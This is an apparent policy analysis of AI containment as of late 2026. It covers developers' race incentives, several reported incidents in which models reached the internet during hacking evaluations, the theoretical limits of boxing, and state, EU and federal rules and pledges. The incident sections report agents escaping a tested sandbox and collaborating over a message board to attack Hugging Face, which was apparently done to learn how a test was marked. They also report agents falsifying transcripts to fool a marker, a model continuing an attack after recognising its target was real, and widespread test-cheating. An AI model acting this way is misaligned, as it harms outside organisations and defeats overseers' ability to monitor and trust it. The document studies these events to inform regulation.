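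Anthropic changed its position more sharply. Until February 2026, it promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company dropped this promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, confirms that the company dropped its commitment to pause but adds that it didn't lower any of its existing protections.

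In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
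- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as long as it needs to match their overall reduction of risk.

The promise about being ahead resembles Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The promise about careful competitors is one that a player in a stag hunt would make. Neither applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a developer would have the most reason to break a containment rule. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. It also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether one of these situations applies.

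Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Their view is as much a reason to want a binding rule as a warning that companies would break one. The companies' policies are voluntary, and Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. If a rule bound every competitor, the companies would lose their main stated reason for making exceptions.

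### The calls to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he said, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

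Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

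Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two need partners, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not cost companies their commercial advantage or the United States its lead. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, waiting has become more valuable in the way Carlsmith's game requires.

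Competitors responded quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman also promised to use the outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little for containment, because the strongest models would still run inside the companies.

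Statements like these are easy to make. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would tend to benefit whoever is ahead. His essay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up, though he may still be right.

Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. This is consistent with the race model, but it shows that developers don't always cut corners when they could. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic's prospectus is less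 encouraging. TheZvi reads it as saying that, apart from the outside evaluators, the company won't limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry does.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. It also describes how competition can push companies towards safety. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could well work for practices that recruits and customers can see, but it would probably do less for the containment of internal models, which few people outside a company know about.

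Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In terms of Carlsmith's game, he seems to give a high *x* to a competitor in California and a low one to the Chinese government. Political leaders have been less open to slowing down at all. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". It is unclear from either remark whether the speaker doubts the danger or can't accept the other side's victory. If both governments put *x* below 0.11, American companies could still be under pressure to race even if they trusted one another completely.

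## Can developers contain their models when they try?

A developer that resists these pressures and honestly tries to contain its models can still fail. OpenAI did in July 2026, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed that their models also broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. None of the companies wanted this to happen, so their accounts are probably the best evidence available of how well containment works for developers who mean to comply.

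### What happened at OpenAI

Covino and colleagues date the escape to around 9 July. The trouble began more than six weeks before that, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. On 26 May, models that should have had no internet access got it. A team at OpenAI noticed at about the same time, but the leaders who handled the later security response didn't realise how serious the problem was.

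In its technical report, OpenAI describes two further chances to stop the models. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the models' activity had crashed an internal service, staff took the service offline and closed the routes the models had found. They restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July the models had found another way onto the internet.

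The attack on Hugging Face followed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's own network started an investigation, and on 20 July, 55 days after the first unintended access, staff connected the attack to OpenAI's models.

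When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it described the test environment as highly isolated. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability.

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents, which are running copies of a model that use software tools to work through tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, focused on 7 to 13 July, and gave the company the right to redact non-public information. Their findings support OpenAI's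 account of the attack, but not its account of May and June or of how staff responded.

The agents seem to have had a narrow aim. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked. Of the 898 ExploitGym problems, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

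*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has left its servers and is trying to evade human control. OpenAI's agents only misbehaved, but they attacked another company for days, and a containment rule should prevent such attacks whatever the motive.

### What did other developers find?

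Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. They found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. When the report was published, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

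The tests came from Irregular, a security firm that works for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, Claude had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data.

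Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that did 1,000 such runs a day would have a failure about every 24 days. But the rate is weak evidence of how often well-built boxes fail, since the failures all came from one supplier's tests. Anthropic later searched much more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases Anthropic found involved the same supplier.

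Irregular also ran tests for Meta and Google. On 5 August, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). Irregular replied that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated (eSecurity Planet, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

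Google's case took longest to become public. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that a Gemini model breached three companies in May and that Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the breaches in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google argued that they didn't warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm.

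| Developer | First unintended access | Developer learned of the breach | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 May | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September |

In each case, the developer learned of the breach roughly two to four months after the first unintended access. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its breach, so other developers may have had similar failures that they haven't looked for. A shared contractor like Irregular can evidently cause containment to fail at several developers, much as shared software could in the example of ten developers.

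The escape of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was milder. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that Frontier Security, an American research firm, saw the model escape a sandbox developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) reports that the sandbox was misconfigured and that the model didn't attack any outside system. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute between Frontier Security and the institute over who was responsible for the configuration. Moonshot had already released the model, so a duty on developers to contain unreleased models would not have covered this test.

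### Were the boxes faulty, or have models outgrown them?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models went through an open connection rather than breaking a barrier, and Anthropic's instructions had told them that nothing they encountered was real. Google's model stopped once it recognised that it had entered real systems, as did the most recent of the three Claude models.

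An incident at the UK AI Security Institute also supports this view. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. But the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' protections against misuse, so the programmer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising.

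OpenAI's case is less simple, but it had also left off protections that it uses in its products. In later experiments, it found that restoring ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also wasn't running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

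OpenAI had tested and approved this sandbox, which is the best evidence that models are becoming too capable for their sandboxes to contain. The models got out through flaws that nobody knew about, and did so again almost as soon as staff had repaired the damage. According to Wijk and colleagues, they also achieved more together than similar agents probably could have alone. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other developers' models to have comparable abilities soon.

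Faulty settings also cannot explain why models carried on after recognising that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs, even though it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real. At OpenAI, some agents declined to join the attack on ethical grounds, but over 90% of those active on the message board at its height quickly took part. Cheating in general is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK institute tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for treating all this as a mostly ordinary problem.

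Faulty set-ups seem to explain most of what happened at Anthropic, Google and Meta and in the Kimi K3 test, but they explain OpenAI's case less well. Anthropic says its newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but it warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

The missing safeguards are only a partial excuse. To find out how dangerous a model could be, a developer has to test it without safeguards, and during that test the box may be the only protection for everyone else. Anthropic accepts that such tests are safe only with proper containment.

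Safeguards may also be too weak when there are many agents. If 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of trying to break out, about 200 will try. If safeguards cut that chance by a factor of 100, the expected number falls to two, but there is still an 86% chance that at least one agent tries. These numbers are invented, and most attempts might fail, but at OpenAI, agents that found a way out told the others about it.

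### Could any box hold a much more capable system?

Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a near-consensus that boxes would at best gain time. A box blocks the escape routes its designers thought of, and a more capable system may find others. The events of July 2026 fit this view worryingly well, because OpenAI's repairs gained about a day against models that were nowhere near superintelligent.

However, those repairs were to a fairly light form of containment. OpenAI's sandbox ran on networked hardware and gave the models access to an internal service they needed for their work. None of the 2026 incidents involved an air gap, let alone the heavy containment that Babcock and colleagues describe, so they provide little evidence about how well stricter boxes would hold the same models. An air gap would probably have kept the models off the internet. With a far more capable system, the weak point might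 be the people who read its answers and act on them, like Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

Another argument about the limits of containment is mathematical. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. They relied on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

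The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists. Give it any program and input, and it always returns the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that first simulates *T* running on *I*, harmlessly. If the simulation ever stops, the new program does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise it doesn't.
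4. The harm checker would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every *T* and *I*, a perfect harm checker can't exist.

It follows that no procedure can block every harmful program and let every harmless one through. A regulator therefore can't expect to have a universal scanner that can certify any developer's model.

The title of the paper claims rather more than this. Nothing in the proof depends on intelligence, and the harmful program could be a few lines long. Antivirus software faces the same kind of limit, and people still find it useful. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it leaves several other options open:

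- A checker can be cautious and block whatever it can't prove safe. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block many harmless ones.
- Engineers can prove that one particular program has a particular safety property, even though no method works for all programs.
- A physical barrier doesn't have to predict what a program will do. A machine without any network connection can't send an email, whatever it is running.

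Turing's result also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, so a perfect check is possible in principle, but it could take longer than the age of the universe. The result is therefore a good reason not to define "shown to be safe" as certainty about everything a model might do, but it doesn't justify giving up on boxes. The practical evidence from 2026 matters more for a containment rule because it concerns boxes that developers use.

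### What would a rule have to assume?

Even a tested sandbox failed at OpenAI, so a rule would have to require that the sandbox actually contain a capable model that tries hard to get out. Developers would also have to test the sandbox again with each stronger model, since one that held the last model may not hold the next. The UK AI Security Institute has published a set of tests for this purpose and considers continual testing essential.

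The result also depends on whether the barriers can fail together. If a box has three barriers and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% if they are independent, but 10% if the same flaw opens all three. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that security controls must be independent, much as Babcock and colleagues recommended in 2017. The duty would also have to cover outside testers, or developers could comply on their own machines while a contractor left the connection open.

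A model's own records may not be good evidence that it stayed contained. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to fool the automated marker, not people, but the falsified transcripts could also mislead an inspector. Inspectors would need at least some records that the model cannot alter.

A rule would also have to assume that honest developers can be wrong for weeks about whether they are complying. In June 2026 Anthropic could have sincerely but wrongly certified that its test models had no internet access. Attacks move much faster than that. OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to high-level control across several groups of servers. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within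 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That policy would have helped on 27 June, when staff had an alert and let the test continue, but not at Anthropic in April, when nobody received an alert.

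## What do current laws and pledges require, and which developers do they cover?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. These laws require large developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them, but none requires developers to contain their models. European law also requires developers to protect their models and reduce serious risks, but mostly lets them choose how. The clearest promise to keep models out of other people's systems is in a voluntary pledge that nobody can enforce.

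### California's law: write a plan and follow it

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the other two state laws. Its text, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the law applies only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

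A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. Three of them bear on containment:

- how it secures the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering, including by its own staff
- how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers

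SB 53 covers internal deployment, because it also requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

But the law sets no minimum standard for any of this. Suppose one company promises in its framework to test hacking abilities only on machines with no network connection, and another promises "appropriate isolation". Both then run the same test in the same networked sandbox. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the danger is the same. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to promise less next time. It could do that quite easily, because a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer also complies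 if it relaxes its safeguards when a competitor does, as long as its framework allows this.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the basic design on the grounds that companies have much of the technical expertise and the risks are changing quickly. The law lets companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose their evidence and gives government bodies the means to check it. This information should help legislators write better rules later. The approach is a reasonable way to learn about the problem, but in the meantime each developer decides how strong to make the box.

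The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which has to be one of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
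3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI's agents hurt nobody in July 2026 and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth item could apply to their escape. Even that is debatable, because the agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI to do so. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that supporters of stricter regulation want a lower threshold that would cover such incidents.

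Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and only large developers face its penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must still publish some basic facts about each model they release, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for them if they fail to do so.

### What has California added since?

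Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws will have to register, and auditors may not review their own earlier work. Auditors with proven expertise in AI risk can also apply for a state credential.

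Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm that its model caused, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives careful companies some reason to pay for one.

California might adopt a stricter law. In September Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety rules, and the results came out in mid-November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces the governor's announcement, which proposes baseline safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would also need "verified risk-containment protocols", which the announcement describes as a means of shutting models down if needed. It doesn't mention isolating models beforehand, though the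 baseline standards could in principle include isolation.

Under California's proposals, state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state has no such power today and that the proposals need the legislature's approval. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators return on 7 December and that one proposal would cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Newsom's position has changed a good deal since 2024, when he vetoed a bill with compulsory audits and an off switch.

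### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote it to follow California's law closely, with the same ten topics and the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million.

The remaining differences mostly make New York a little stricter. A developer there must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. It needs the state's agreement to set its own schedule for reporting on internal use. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, so "appropriate isolation" might not be enough, though a detailed description of a weak sandbox would still comply.

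The maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million.

Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that disclosure to the state and whistleblower protections begin in 2027, and safety frameworks and audits in 2028. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must report critical incidents within 72 hours,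 or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the compulsory yearly audit is the first in any American law on frontier AI. A developer that qualifies as large after the start date gets 90 days before the duty applies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must examine whether the developer complies with the Act and assess its internal controls for compliance. The auditor could therefore catch a company that used a networked sandbox after promising an air gap, but should pass one that had promised only a networked sandbox.

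Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. That seems right for large companies, but this standard does not require them to isolate a model.

### Europe and China

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that make developers assess and disclose their risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers in Europe report this information directly to regulators, whereas California makes them publish it.

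The Act also covers more developers. Since August 2025, its duties for general-purpose models have applied to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

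Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter treats a model that copies itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, and lists sandboxes around models among the protections. Signatories may use a different measure if it achieves the same aim. These provisions are probably the closest that any law now in force comes to a containment rule, but they are mainly about protecting the weights. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without moving their own weights, so the general duty to reduce systemic risk would have to cover that kind of escape. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

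The Act has a large gap for models that stay inside a company. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its systemic-risk duties can apply to the development of a model that the company later offers in Europe, but a developer that kept its best model entirely for its own use could largely avoid them.

China's rules also concentrate on public services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the government. Regulators can order corrections or suspend a service, and other Chinese laws provide for further penalties. The measures have no compute threshold. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public,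 so they don't cover a laboratory's internal tests and deployment. An official framework from September 2025 discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but it is non-binding guidance.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI. At the time, no federal law required developers to be able to stop their own models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives the escape at OpenAI as one of two reasons for the bill.

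The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of compute, at the market price of cloud computing in the United States.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
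- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The federal bill's $100 million test depends on the price of computing, unlike the states' fixed number of operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so the model would be above both thresholds. If the rent fell to $1, the same training would cost $69 million, and the federal bill would no longer cover the model even though it would be no less dangerous. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct for this.

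The ambiguity in the revenue test matters more. If "such technology" means large AI systems in general, every leading company would soon qualify. If it means the particular system, the bill would not cover a model released this year until at least next January, because that model earned nothing last year, and the newest and most capable models would often be exempt. The sponsors presumably intend the first reading.

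A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities or returning customers to an earlier version. These could be useful when a hospital or a power company depends on the system.

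After an incident, the Secretary could order the company to take any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The process would then go as follows:

1. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, warns its users and preserves the weights and records.
2. It confirms that it has done so, and the government checks through an audit, an on-site inspection or the system's own data.
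3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while it waits.
4. The Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

The fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, which include ignoring an order. A company that defied a shutdown order for 30 days could owe $600 million. The bill exempts trivial violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

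This is a substantial power, but it doesn't require containment. A company could comply while running its most dangerous model on an ordinary networked machine, as long as it could turn the machine off. Someone also has to know there is a reason to turn it off, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own models until a week after the attack ended. An off switch would be even less useful against a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

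The bill also seems not to cover the incident that inspired it. Covered incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. But these count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models escaped during a structured test, as did the Anthropic, Google and Meta models that broke into real organisations.

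The government could reply that the exception covers only what happens inside the test. The bill defines red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. This is a sensible reading, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company facing $20 million a day would dispute the point. Congress could remove the ambiguity by adding that a test ends when the model leaves the test environment.

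The 2025 Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy develop containment protocols comes closer to requiring a box. It isn't law either.

### Can governments use laws written for other purposes?

Lieu's office gives one other reason for the bill. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce suspended access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, using export controls, the laws that restrict what companies may send or sell abroad. The bill's sponsors say the department acted because of the models' advanced hacking abilities, and they call this an awkward use of the law.

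The episode shows that the federal government can already stop a company from offering a model. But export law is limited as a substitute for a containment rule because it governs who receives a product or technology, especially abroad. It is poorly suited to controlling how an American company uses a model in its own offices. It also lacks the conditions that the Kill Switch Act would set for a shutdown, such as proportionate action and a deadline for answering an appeal. Developers can't easily prepare for a shutdown order if they don't know what would trigger it.

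Courts might also create a duty to contain AI models. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that the case rests on consumer protection law and public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers or disturbs the community. Attorney General Rob Bonta counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment".

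If that argument succeeds, weak containment could be unlawful in California even though no statute requires containment. Public nuisance has no compute or revenue threshold, so the argument could in principle apply to a small developer too. But a court would judge one company's conduct after the event, and other developers would have to work out for themselves how strong their containment needs to be.

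### The White House pledge and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives much of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

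1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment and "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The promise about hacking is stronger than anything in the state laws because it is a promise about results. A company that followed a weak plan would still break the promise if a model got into someone else's computers. The escapes earlier in 2026 would all have violated it.

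Breaking the promise carries no penalty, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking with self-regulation for now. The promise could become enforceable if a large developer copied it into the framework it publishes under SB 53, because California could then fine the company for breaking it.

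Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories, and neither was any Chinese developer.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France organised. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes what developers promised:

- to publish their models' abilities, limits and known risks
- to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them
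- to set up ways of interrupting them
- to strengthen internal oversight

The tests would focus especially on malicious use and loss of control. Governments and companies would also improve early warnings about serious incidents. Like the Kill Switch Act, the promises emphasize being able to stop a model, and they don't include isolating one. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gives no timetable or sanctions.

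The signatories of the Paris Call include six countries and ten companies, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary attended the meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore signed both pledges, while Google and Meta have signed only the American one.

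### The rules compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 and largest penalty | Whom it covers | What it requires on containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force; $1 million per violation | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a plan and follow it, including for weights and internal use |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029; auditors can lose their registration | AI auditors | Nothing |
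| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; $1 million, then $3 million | As in California, but only non-governmental bodies | As in California, in more detail |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Publish a plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit |
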